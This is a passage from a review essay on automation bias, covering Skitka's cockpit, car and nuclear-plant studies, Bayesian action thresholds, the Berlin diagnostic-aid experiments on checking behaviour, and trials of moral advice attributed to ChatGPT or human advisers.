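The students with an aid obeyed 65% of its wrong directives and missed 41% of the events it did not announce. Skitka's later experiment on crews and training also found more errors on wrong directives than on unannounced events, with averages of 3.25 and 1.85 out of six. This pattern could occur with or without commission bias.

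One reason is that the two kinds of event gave students different amounts of time. A red gauge stayed red for ten seconds, but a student could obey a message as soon as it appeared. Suppose a student looks at the gauges at random, once every 11 seconds on average, and always responds correctly after looking. The student will miss about 40% of unannounced red gauges, because the probability of not looking for ten seconds is e^(−10/11). If the student takes five seconds to obey a message, the probability of not looking first is e^(−5/11), or about 63%.

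Those figures are close to the real error rates, even though this imaginary student never prefers the computer to a gauge. The five seconds is an assumption, and the events on the map had different timing. But a gap as large as the one Skitka found could come entirely from differences in how long people had to look.

The errors also involve different mental steps. Missing an unannounced event is a failure to notice, whereas a student who obeys a wrong directive may have seen the gauge and chosen to follow the computer instead. Jovchevski and colleagues define weak automation bias as following an aid without consulting the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias as following it despite knowing that evidence. Commission bias would be easiest to recognise in the strong form, but counting errors does not distinguish the two forms.

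The third difficulty is the baseline, the rate at which people make these errors without an aid. It hardly affected the ranking in Skitka's experiment, because students without an aid made almost no errors of either kind, but it can affect the ranking a great deal in harder tasks.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error with and without an aid. They gave 120 senior medical students nine imaginary patients and a list of medicines to prescribe for each. Only one medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. In some cases the prescribing system warned of the dangerous medicine, in some it gave no warnings, and in some it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The students could consult a drug reference at any time. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally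 wrong, and had instructed them to always double-check and to trust the reference if the two disagreed.

The last column of this table, calculated from the researchers' figures, is the rise in errors divided by the share of cases that students got right without an aid.

| Error | No aid | Faulty aid | Rise | Rise as a share of correct unaided responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 77.8% | 28.7 points | 56% |
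| Withholding the safe medicine | 7.4% | 64.3% | 56.9 points | 61% |

Omission errors were more common than commission errors in the raw error rates, the reverse of Skitka's result. After subtracting the errors students made without an aid, false alerts raised the error rate twice as much as missing alerts did. But students without an aid had already missed nearly half of the dangerous prescriptions, so missing alerts could add fewer errors. As a share of what students would otherwise have got right, the two effects were almost the same size. The same calculation for Skitka's students gives 39% for unannounced events and 65% for wrong directives, so the gap remains in that study.

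In the prescribing experiment, the faulty system made both mistakes with the same patient, so some students may have dealt with the false alert, assumed they had found the problem and stopped looking. This would inflate the number of omission errors. When the system worked correctly, students prescribed the dangerous medicine in only 8.3% of cases.

Unusually, a student who obeyed a false alert in this study made a "commission error" by leaving out a medicine that the patient needed. To prescribe it, the student had to override the alert and give a reason. Omission bias could therefore have made students more likely to obey the alert, since prescribing a drug after a warning means risking harm by one's own action. The extra work of giving a reason could have had the same effect.

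Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice also did not control for how much people expected each kind of error. Someone who has already caught the aid giving bad advice may watch for more of it. The researchers therefore examined only the aid's first failure. Two groups diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group wrong advice and the other group none. A third group worked without an aid throughout.

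Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did, though participants whose aid gave no advice took longer to reach a diagnosis. This is better evidence than the student experiment that wrong advice does more damage, because both groups had the same good experience with the aid before its first failure. It still does not show that people saw the contradicting evidence and sided with the computer. Failing to check could also explain the difference, because someone who doesn't check can accept wrong advice but has to work out an answer when the aid gives no advice. To separate failing to check from being unwilling to disagree, an experimenter has to make sure that people know what the other instruments show, as Skitka did in her scenario studies.

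## Do people follow the machine or the call to act?

In the simulator studies, the aid usually told people to act while the gauges usually indicated that they should do nothing, so deferring to the computer and preferring to act would have led to the same errors.

Some of the simulator evidence counts against a general urge to act. Skitka's students had correctly pressed the reset button many times when three gauges went red together, but they tended to follow the aid's instruction to press a different button. A preference for action cannot explain why they chose the wrong button, or why the crews with the automated checklist chose the wrong engine. It could still explain errors where the right response was to do nothing, as it was for the pilots with the false fire alert.

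Skitka separated the two motives by giving students written scenarios, a method she took from research on reasoning errors. In a well-known example, two women arrive at the airport half an hour late. One learns that her flight left on time, the other that hers was delayed and left three minutes ago. Many people expect the second woman to feel worse, although both missed their flights. A scenario gives readers all the relevant information, so a strange answer can't result from failing to look for it. If students still sided with the computer after reading that the gauges were more reliable, they would be discounting the gauges.

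### Two engines, one shutdown

Seventy students read the cockpit case, in which the computer points to engine 1 and the gauges to engine 2. Skitka first checked that they understood what each source recommended. They then chose an engine 18 times. Each time, they were told how often the computer was right (90%, 80% or 50%), how often the gauges were right (the same three levels), and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

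Each choice scored +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. Every level of the computer's reliability appeared with every level of the gauges' reliability, so a student who favoured neither source would average 0. A student with an average of M followed the computer in a fraction (1 + M)/2 of the choices.

The overall average was 0.01, so the students followed the computer in 50.5% of their choices. They paid close attention to the stated reliabilities. An F ratio compares the differences between conditions with the variation expected from chance, and a value near 1 means no detectable effect. F was 87.79 for the computer's reliability and 76.79 for the gauges', but below 0.01 for the distance to the airport. When one source was more reliable, the great majority followed it. When the two were equally reliable, the averages leaned slightly towards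 the computer, but not by enough to distinguish them from zero.

Ignoring the airport's distance was correct, because a distant airport makes shutting down the wrong engine more dangerous, whichever engine that is. The two mistakes are equally bad, so the action threshold doesn't favour either engine. The best rule is therefore to follow the source that is more often right.

Few individual students averaged exactly 0. The most common scores were 0.33 and −0.33, and Skitka took this to mean that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges. But many students may have had a favourite source that they used only to break ties. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in six, and the two were tied in six. A student who always followed the more reliable source and sided with the computer in every tie would follow the computer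 12 times and the gauges 6 times, which gives a score of exactly 0.33. Siding with the gauges in every tie gives −0.33.

Personality explained little of the difference. Closed-minded students leaned slightly towards the computer (a correlation of 0.26), and in the later scenarios, so did students who disliked ambiguity (0.26) or preferred order (0.27). Skitka found no trait that mattered in more than one scenario. With about ten traits per study, chance alone would produce one such correlation in every two studies. But all three traits come from the same questionnaire, which measures the desire for a definite answer, so a weak common tendency is possible.

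### When only one source calls for action

The cockpit study found no general deference to the computer, but it couldn't test whether people prefer action, because both options were actions. In the next study, 69 other students imagined driving a car with an on-board computer. Half read the version described earlier, in which the gauges show trouble and the computer finds none. The other half read a version in which the gauges read normal, but a computerised voice reports an overheating engine with no oil pressure and recommends turning the car off at once.

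The scoring was the same as before, so the two possible motives predict different results. Students who defer to computers would score above zero in both groups. Students who prefer to act would score above zero when the computer recommends stopping and below zero when the gauges indicate stopping.

The scores followed the second pattern. They averaged −0.01 overall, but the students tended to follow whichever source called for stopping (F = 14.35). If the two groups were equal in size, that F ratio and its error term imply that the groups' averages differed by about 0.42 and that the students chose to pull over in about 60% of cases.

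The students leaned towards the source that called for action in eight of the nine combinations of reliability. The exception was when the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges were right 90% of the time. The students then followed the gauges equally often whether the gauges implied stopping or driving on. When these reliabilities were reversed, the students still leaned towards the source that called for action. They thus gave some weight to a gauge that signalled trouble even when it was right only half the time, but not to a warning from an equally unreliable computer. Because this difference rests on one combination out of nine, it is only weak evidence that the students did not defer to the computer.

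In the last study, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant. For half, the computer sounds an alarm, reports that the reactor core is overheating and recommends an emergency shutdown, but the gauges show nothing wrong. For the other half, the gauges show the core overheating, but the computer reports that all systems are fine. A shutdown dumps thousands of gallons of water into the core and can cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours.

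When the computer recommended a shutdown, the average score was 0.36, so students followed the computer in 68% of their choices. When the gauges indicated a shutdown and the computer reported that all was well, the average was −0.38, so students followed the gauges in 69% of their choices and the computer in only 31%. Students were no more likely to follow the computer's recommendation to shut down than the gauges' warning, but they were far more likely to follow that recommendation than the computer's all-clear.

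The following table sets out the three studies. The percentages and intervals come from Skitka's means, standard deviations and numbers of students.

| Scenario | Students | Mean score | Choices that followed the computer | 95% confidence interval | F for the effect of which source called for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 70 | 0.01 | 50.5% | 46% to 55% | Both sources called for action |
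| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 49.5% | 43% to 56% | 14.35 |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 52% | 44% to 60% | 30.87 |

The intervals rule out a strong overall preference for the computer but not a weak one. The small preference for the computer in the nuclear study probably comes from the study's design. The two group means, 0.36 and −0.38, would average −0.01 if the groups were the same size, so the reported 0.04 suggests that slightly more students had the version in which the computer called for action.

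Commission bias should appear whether the machine recommends acting or waiting, but in these scenarios it appeared in neither case. The students were reluctant to ignore a report of danger, whichever source it came from.

### The effect of risk

In the car study, Skitka also varied how dangerous it was to stop. In half the choices the driver was in a safe and familiar neighbourhood, and in the other half in one known to be unsafe. In the safe neighbourhood, students preferred to pull over, even when the less reliable source recommended it. In the unsafe one, they had no detectable preference for stopping or driving on.

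In the nuclear study, she varied the danger of doing nothing. In half the choices, an overheating core could release radioactivity and harm people nearby, and in the other half it posed no health threat. Students preferred the shutdown in both versions, but much more strongly when there was a health threat (F = 27.33, compared with 7.05 without one).

Skitka calls this preference an action bias and describes acting on the less reliable source as the less rational choice "from a reliability point of view". But a rational person would consider more than reliability. A dangerous neighbourhood raises a, the loss from acting needlessly, which raises the action threshold a/(a + m), and students became less inclined to act. Radioactivity raises m, the loss from a miss, which lowers the threshold, and they became more inclined to act. Someone who minimised expected loss would change their choices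 in the same directions.

### When the less reliable source should win

Suppose a computer that is 80% reliable reports a fault, while gauges that are 90% reliable show none. Suppose also that the chance of a fault was 50% before either reading, that each source is as reliable when there is a fault as when there isn't, and that the two make errors independently.

If there is a fault, the computer reports it with probability 0.8 and the gauges miss it with probability 0.1. If there is no fault, the computer gives a false alarm with probability 0.2 and the gauges correctly show nothing with probability 0.9. The probability of a fault, given this disagreement, is therefore

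(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.04/0.13 = 4/13, or about 31%.

The fault is probably not real, but acting is still right if 4/13 is above the threshold a/(a + m), which is true when m is more than 2.25 times a. A supervisor who thinks a release of radioactivity is more than 2.25 times as bad as a few hours without electricity should therefore shut the reactor down, even though the more reliable source shows nothing wrong.

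When the two sources are equally reliable, their reports cancel out and the probability stays at one half. Acting is then right whenever a miss is even slightly worse than a needless shutdown. In the car study, the preference for action was strongest when the reliabilities were equal, which is where a difference in harm between the two errors should matter most.

The answer depends heavily on the starting probability, which the scenarios did not state. Reactor cores rarely overheat. If the probability of a fault was 1% before either reading, the same disagreement would leave it below half a percent, and a shutdown would be right only if a miss were more than about 220 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown. Some people would accept that ratio for a release of radioactivity, but the case for a shutdown is much weaker when an overheating core poses no threat to health.

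Shared errors also weaken the case for acting. If the two sources err independently, both are wrong in 2% of cases, only the gauges in 8%, and only the computer in 18%, so the probability of a fault is again 8/(8 + 18), or 4/13. Now suppose that a shared sensor makes both wrong in 5% of cases. The other two figures fall to 5% and 15%, the probability of a fault falls to one quarter, and acting is justified only if a miss is more than three times as bad as acting unnecessarily. If the computer is wrong every time the gauges are, it is never right when they disagree, and acting on its warning is not justified however bad a miss would be.

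People may not take this kind of dependence into account. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that gave separate outputs for two kinds of data. Participants followed the combined advice more often when the outputs agreed, although both came from the same model and the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the outputs agreed. The experiment concerned agreement, whereas Skitka's students faced disagreement, but it suggests people can treat two readings as independent evidence when they are not.

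A rational person could therefore have produced the pattern that Skitka calls action bias. The scenarios don't show that her students were rational either, because nobody knows what probabilities they assumed or how serious they considered each mistake. To demonstrate a bias towards action, an experimenter would have to state the starting probability and how serious each mistake is, or pay participants accordingly, and then find that they act even when the probability is below the threshold.

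Of the three studies, only the cockpit study has a clear standard, because the two mistakes were equally bad there. It is also the study where the students most clearly followed that standard.

### Why the students did not show omission bias

The preference for action may be consistent with the earlier studies in which people preferred harm by omission. In the medical decisions that Spranca and colleagues used, both acting and not acting risked brain damage, so a preference about how the harm came about could affect the choice. In the nuclear scenario, a mistaken shutdown cuts off electricity, while a mistaken decision to wait may expose people to radioactivity. Students could have had some omission bias and still chosen the shutdown because the other mistake was so much worse.

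Acting was also the normal response. In the nuclear scenario with the alarming gauges, the supervisor has been trained to perform an emergency shutdown under those conditions. In the corresponding car scenario, the signs are bad ones that require stopping, according to the owner's manual. Under norm theory, leaving the reactor running is then the choice that would need an excuse. Jumping was similarly the normal response for the goalkeepers.

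### What the scenarios could not separate

In the car and nuclear scenarios, the source that called for action always reported a fault, while the other reported that nothing was wrong. The students may have taken a specific report of trouble more seriously than a normal reading, without preferring action itself. A scenario that warned against action would distinguish these explanations. For example, a computer might report that a pump has failed and that shutting down the reactor would therefore be dangerous. Students who took warnings more seriously would leave the reactor running, while students who preferred action would shut it down.

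In the story, the students also always read that one source had found a fault before they read that the other source contradicted it. Some of their preference for acting may be a preference for the first thing they read.

The phrase "correct 80% of the time" is also ambiguous because it doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed faults, and their rates can differ greatly. In a plant where faults are rare, a gauge stuck on normal would be correct nearly all the time, but its reading would be worthless as evidence. Students who suspected that a normal reading was weaker evidence than an alarm would have had another reason to act.

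Skitka gives the highest reliability in the airplane and car studies as 90% in some places and 99% in others. This discrepancy matters little for the average scores, because both sources had the same levels, but it matters a great deal for judging whether a choice was rational. Suppose a fault was as likely as not beforehand, and an 80% reliable computer reports one while 99% reliable gauges show none. The probability of a fault is then about 4%, and acting is right only if missing a fault is at least about 25 times as bad as stopping needlessly.

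Her description of the nuclear study is also inconsistent about the number of choices. She mentions 18, but two levels of reliability for each of the two sources and two levels of risk make only eight combinations. The F ratio and its error term imply a gap between the two groups of about 0.73 if each student made eight choices, but only 0.49 if each made 18. The reported averages differ by 0.74, which fits eight choices.

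The more serious limits concern the participants and the task. The participants were all students taking part for course credit, and they faced no consequences for choosing badly. They had unlimited time to read two percentages printed side by side, and the percentages changed from one choice to the next, which would suggest to most people that they were meant to compare them. The pilots with the false fire alert, by contrast, had an alarm in front of them and an aircraft to fly. The scenarios show that people can weigh a computer against a gauge when someone has laid out the evidence, but Skitka concluded that people who obey wrong directives in a simulator have mostly failed to check that evidence.

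Finally, the studies compared two machines, a computer that interprets the state of an engine and a gauge that displays it, so they cannot show whether people would treat the same recommendation differently if it came from a colleague.

### The same advice from a person and a machine

Some later experiments make this last comparison and also vary whether the advice is to act or not. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the "switch" version, a person can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the person can stop it by pushing a stranger onto the track. Participants read advice for or against the sacrifice, attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser, and then said whether the sacrifice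 was right.

The advice changed people's judgements in both versions of the trolley dilemma, to a similar degree whether or not they knew it came from a chatbot. In the bridge version, among people told that the advice came from a moral adviser, 72% approved of pushing the stranger when advised in favour of it and 17% when advised against it. Among those told it came from ChatGPT, the figures were 63% and 25%. The advice had less influence when people knew it came from a chatbot, but the difference just missed statistical significance.

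Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Excluding the others probably makes the advice look more influential than it would be across all participants. It should also make any difference between the advisers easier to see, because it removes people who hadn't noticed which adviser they had.

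In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report a second experiment that repeated the bridge version with 1,269 people who passed the same test. They also removed the supporting argument from half of the advice. The table shows the percentage who thought pushing the stranger was right.

| Advice | Moral adviser, with argument | Moral adviser, without argument | ChatGPT, with argument | ChatGPT, without argument |
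|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger | 75% | 78% | 70% | 77% |
| Do not push the stranger | 18% | 19% | 27% | 23% |

Neither the adviser nor the argument made a statistically significant difference. People agreed with ChatGPT in 70% to 77% of cases when it recommended pushing and in 73% to 77% when it advised against pushing. If people were especially reluctant to ignore a machine, ChatGPT would have been more influential than the moral adviser, but it was slightly less influential for both recommendations. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people in a dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the choice.

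These results agree with Skitka's on the source of the advice, but they are weaker evidence about action. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* points out that in standard dilemmas of this kind, acting always saves more lives than not acting. Advice to push the stranger therefore favors both acting and saving more lives. The participants also only judged what was right and did not have to do anything. Neither experiment included a group that received no advice, so they cannot show whether advice to act changed more minds than advice to refrain.

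Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a group of 111 people in Japan who received no advice. Of these, 50.5% approved of the sacrifice in the switch version and 22.5% in the bridge version. In a second survey, 1,814 people responded to these dilemmas and two other kinds of decision after receiving advice labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or an expert. In the switch version, advice under either label moved people's judgements in the direction recommended. In the bridge version, it had no detectable effect under either label.

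The bridge result conflicts with the large effects that Krügel and colleagues found, and culture or wording may explain the difference. Ikeda's comparison group also answered a separate survey that included several other questionnaires. But neither set of experiments found that a machine's advice to act was harder to resist than a person's.

An older study looked at medical decisions rather than moral dilemmas. In *Do patients trust computers?*, Promberger and Baron (2006) asked people to decide in several scenarios whether to have an operation, given a recommendation from either a physician or a computer program. They were more likely to follow the physician. This comparison of advisers does not by itself show whether a recommendation to operate was more persuasive than a recommendation to wait.

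*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 people made numerical forecasts, sometimes with a single adviser and sometimes with two recommendations shown together. With a single adviser, a company's AI had more influence on the final forecast than a human expert when influence was estimated with a statistical model (weights of 0.65 and 0.55). When the researchers instead measured how far each person moved towards the advice, the expert had slightly more influence than the AI (0.44 compared with 0.38). Because the result reverses with the method of measurement, any preference for one source is probably small. The experiment also cannot test a preference for action, because a forecast has no option that amounts to doing nothing.

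Research on blame compares humans and machines that either act or refrain from acting. In the first experiment of *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants seemed to care less about which choice the agent made in a trolley problem than about whether the agent was a human or an AI. But they were judging a decision the machine had already made, and people can respond differently to a machine's advice.

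Skitka asked for further tests of the preference for action in more realistic settings, including a full flight simulation. No published experiment appears to have done this, or to have repeated her scenarios with professionals or with stated costs. Kahn and colleagues still list the omission form of automation bias for future research. The evidence that distinguishes the influence of the machine from that of the call to act therefore comes mainly from two scenarios and 130 students, with indirect support from the experiments on moral advice.

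## Do people check the other evidence before they comply?

Three things could explain why a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on the computer's advice. He may never have looked at the gauges (incomplete checking), he may have looked without taking in what they showed (inattentive checking), or he may have read them correctly but given them too little weight (discounting).

All three lead to the same error, so we cannot distinguish them by error rates. They differ in what the person looks at, how long they look at it, and what happens when someone makes sure they know all the evidence.

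| Explanation | What the person looks at | Time spent on the contrary evidence | What the person does once all the evidence is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | Not everything needed to expose the error | Little or none | Stops following the wrong advice |
| Inattentive checking | Everything needed | No more than when the aid is right | Stops following the wrong advice |
| Discounting | Everything needed | Usually more, because there is a conflict to resolve | Keeps following the wrong advice |

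Time is the weakest of these signs. A person who trusts the aid completely might see a contrary reading and dismiss it at once.

### Skitka's argument for incomplete checking

Skitka argued that most commission errors come from a "short-circuited analysis", in which people act before looking for other evidence. She reasoned that if people discounted gauges, the students in her written scenarios should have favoured the computer, but overall they did not. She found this encouraging because designers can make gauges easier to notice, but a habit of discounting whatever contradicts a computer would be very hard to correct.

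The scenarios are evidence against discounting, but they can't show which of the other two explanations is right, because Skitka made sure the students had taken in what both sources recommended. Her simulator couldn't distinguish between those two explanations either, because the gauges were always on the screen and she had no record of who looked at them.

The argument also holds only if people weigh evidence in a simulator as they do on paper. A student busy with a joystick might discount a gauge reading they would take seriously on paper.

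### Recording what people open

Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin recorded which evidence people checked by making them click to see it. After several hours of training, engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, a warning light came on and an automated aid named the fault, such as a blocked valve. To check the diagnosis, a student had to click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds.

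Each fault had its own symptoms, so the researchers knew which readings a student needed to confirm or reject a diagnosis. The computer logged whether the student had opened those readings before ordering a repair. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. The researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and to check its diagnoses.

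*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports one of these experiments, with an analysis of 23 students who each dealt with 14 faults. The aid diagnosed 11 faults correctly, failed to announce two and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. Seventeen students (about 74%) ordered the wrong repair. Of these, about 80% had not opened all the readings that would have exposed the mistake.

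Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had also been checking less from the start. On the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, they opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for students who later caught the mistake. This is good evidence for incomplete checking, because the difference existed before the aid gave any wrong diagnosis.

This finding fits less well with Skitka's further conclusion that commission and omission errors both come from a general loss of vigilance. The students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had monitored the system between alarms about as closely as the others, and they did not miss significantly more of the unannounced faults. But with 23 students, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

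### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report an earlier experiment of this kind in which only 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In that experiment and the one by Bahner and colleagues, only a minority of the participants who had checked everything made the error. Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment had a different result.

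In one experiment, 42 students used one of three diagnostic aids and 14 others worked without one. One aid only named the fault, another also listed the steps for dealing with it, and the third carried out those steps if the student agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students, 18 accepted it, and the type of aid made no significant difference. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. At that error rate, about three of the 42 would have misdiagnosed it without an aid.

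Of the 18 who ordered the wrong repair, only seven had not opened a reading they needed. The other 11 had opened everything.

Students who caught the aid's mistake spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit. Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues inferred that many of them had looked at the readings without taking in what they showed. They thought it unlikely that these students had misunderstood the readings, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. But a student who noticed the contradiction and immediately sided with the aid could also have spent no longer than usual.

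They therefore ran a second experiment with 88 students. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the student then answered questions about which readings they had opened and what these had shown. Only 11 students accepted the diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower.

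The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, accepted its diagnosis anyway, and couldn't give a clear reason.

| Experiment | Students with an aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had not opened everything needed | Had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | about 14 | about 3 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
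| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had already described the second experiment, so their results are not a separate replication.

In the two later experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it, so incomplete checking can't be the whole explanation. That proportion depends partly on how much people check in general, because when nearly everyone checks, most of those who make mistakes will have checked too. Students in the first of these two experiments opened more than 90% of the readings they needed while the aid was working properly, whereas Bahner's students opened about 60% of a broader set of relevant readings.

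It is less certain that the four students with faulty recall had failed to take in the readings. Like the pilots who remembered signs of fire that had not been there, a student may have seen the low nitrogen flow, followed the aid anyway, and later remembered the flow as normal. Only four of the 77 students who caught the mistake had trouble recalling their readings, but those 77 had based their decision on the readings, which would have made the readings easier to remember.

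Between one and five of the 88 students in the second experiment therefore discounted the evidence. In the first experiment, nobody asked the students what they had seen, so the number could be anywhere from zero to 11 out of 42. Discounting seems to be uncommon in this task, although up to about a quarter of the students in the first experiment may have done it.

### When a check is worth the trouble

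The students checked less when checking took more work. In the first experiment, while the aid was working properly, they completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for faults that required two readings, 93.1% for faults that required three or four, and 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required them to adjust the system and watch how it responded. Students whose aid carried out the repair steps for them checked the least on these complex faults. They usually opened the readings but skipped the adjustments.

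Over time, the students also opened fewer readings that were useful but not strictly necessary, while still opening nearly all the necessary ones. Their checking became more efficient rather than more careless.

Even leaving out a necessary check can be reasonable. Let q be the probability that the aid is wrong, L the loss from following wrong advice, and c the cost of checking. If a check always exposes a mistake, it is worth making when

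c < qL.

In Skitka's simulator, six of the aid's 94 directives were wrong, so q, the chance that a directive was wrong, was about 0.064. A check was worth making only if the loss from checking was less than about 6% of the loss from obeying a wrong directive. Looking away from the joystick task for a moment causes some loss, and Skitka did not tell the students how much a joystick error mattered compared with a wrong button. Someone who follows an aid without checking may therefore be using limited attention sensibly.

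*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) cites a similar argument by Wickens and Dixon, that operators may know an aid is imperfect and still depend on it because they need their attention for other work. This defence is weaker for the Berlin students, who had explicit instructions to check. It doesn't apply to students who opened all the readings but failed to take them in.

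### A model based on attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both incomplete and inattentive checking with one model. People often have several tasks and cannot give them all their full attention. If an aid handles one of them well, that task is the easiest to neglect.

Each correct recommendation increases the person's trust, and the person then checks fewer instruments or checks them less carefully. As long as the aid is right, this saves effort and does no harm, so the person has no reason to check more and may check even less. When the aid makes a mistake, the person lacks the information needed to notice. They then make an omission error if the aid was silent, or a commission error if it gave wrong advice.

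A failure that the person does notice instead lowers trust and leads to more checking. The strength of these effects depends on the person, the situation and the aid, which helps explain why the same aid can make some people careless but not others.

The second Berlin experiment tested parts of this model. Students' trust rose as the aid made correct diagnoses and dropped sharply after a wrong one, but their checking was less closely tied to their trust. Students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses without an earlier failure opened an average of 92% of the necessary readings, and this share did not decline significantly over the session. Three of these 22 students then accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with six of the 22 who had seen only five correct diagnoses. Under the model, the longer run of correct advice should have led to more errors, but it was followed by slightly fewer,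 and the difference was not significant.

Manzey and colleagues note that this kind of effect normally develops over months or years, which a laboratory session can't reproduce. Trust may also need to reach a certain level before people check less. Still, the experiment shows that people don't necessarily check less as their trust grows.

It is also uncertain how much competing tasks matter. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from earlier studies that people neglect automated tasks when manual tasks compete for their attention. But the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment had no joystick to control, and they still followed most of the false alerts, which they could have checked in a drug reference. Prescribing may be demanding enough to leave little attention for checking, or the students may have avoided the effort of looking things up. The error rates alone don't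 show which students opened the reference, or whether those who did believed it.

### Advice as evidence

In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Loft and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how advice enters a decision, using people's choices and response times. Participants detected conflicts between aircraft in a simulated air traffic control task, either without an aid or with one that was right 75% or 95% of the time. Those with an aid were more accurate than those without one when the advice was correct, but made more errors when it was wrong.

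The researchers fitted an evidence accumulation model to the results. These models assume that evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and that a person responds once the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. Researchers can use them to tell whether an aid changes how a person uses the evidence on the screen or whether its advice counts as evidence by itself.

Suppose the threshold is 12 units of evidence, and two aircraft on safe courses provide 4 units per second for "safe" and 2 for "conflict". The participant correctly answers "safe" after 3 seconds. Now suppose the aid wrongly reports a conflict. If it acts as an adviser, it might slow the evidence for "safe" to 3 units per second, so the participant still answers correctly, but after 4 seconds. If the advice instead adds 3 units per second directly to "conflict", that answer reaches the threshold after 2.4 seconds,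 and the participant gets it wrong.

Participants treated the 75% reliable aid's output mainly as advice. The 95% reliable aid's advice also directly influenced their responses, and this effect was stronger in people who trusted the aid more. Correct answers given against wrong advice took longer than comparable answers given without an aid. The advice therefore affected people even when they rejected it, which would not have happened if they had ignored either the aid or the aircraft.

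This is closer to discounting than anything observed in the Berlin experiments, but it doesn't show that people gave the advice too much weight. If an aid is equally reliable whether or not there is a conflict, then by Bayes' rule a warning should multiply the odds of a conflict by 3 when the aid is 75% reliable and by 19 when it is 95% reliable. People should therefore rely much more on the better aid, which will lead them to make more errors on the few occasions when it is wrong. Finding a bias would require comparing the weight people gave the advice with the weight it deserved. The comparison with unaided participants also can't show whether a human adviser would have had the same influence.

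### When compliance is reluctance to ignore the machine

Incomplete and inattentive checking both explain why people follow wrong advice, but neither is commission bias. In the earlier cockpit example, a pilot who hasn't looked at the gauge, or has looked without taking in the reading, still puts the probability of a fire at 0.32. That is above the action threshold of 0.2, so he is right to shut down the engine given what he believes, and his mistake was in how he checked. If he knew the gauge read normal, he would lower the probability to 0.05 and override the warning.

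A pilot who discounts the gauge knows it reads normal but underestimates how much this should change his mind. He might lower his estimate of the probability of a fire only to 0.24, and so still shut down the engine. If he discounts the gauge because the computer contradicts it, he is reluctant to ignore the computer. If he would discount it just as much when a colleague shouted "fire", the computer has no special influence.

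Another pilot might accept that the probability is only 0.05 and comply anyway, perhaps because he would find it harder to justify ignoring a real warning than obeying a false one. He understands the evidence, but his reason for complying has lowered the probability at which he is willing to act. This is the clearest form of commission bias. The Berlin student who knew that the readings contradicted the aid might be an example, but nobody can tell without knowing the student's reason.

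Alberdi and colleagues make a similar distinction for omission errors in breast screening, where a computer marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They suggest that when the computer has marked nothing, readers may search less thoroughly, treat the lack of marks as more informative than the designers intended, or demand stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient. Only the last is a change in the reader's threshold. In their case study, the computer helped some readers with some cases and hindered others, and it could influence even readers who reported distrusting it.

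In practice, not checking is harder to tell apart from not wanting to disagree. A pilot who dreads overriding the computer has a reason not to look at a gauge that might force him to do it, and a log of his actions would record only the incomplete check. Researchers could separate the two by showing people all the evidence, asking them how likely a real problem is, and seeing whether they follow the aid even when their own estimate is below the threshold for acting. Neither Skitka's scenarios nor the Berlin experiments included such an estimate.

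## Why might ignoring a recommendation feel riskier than acting on it?

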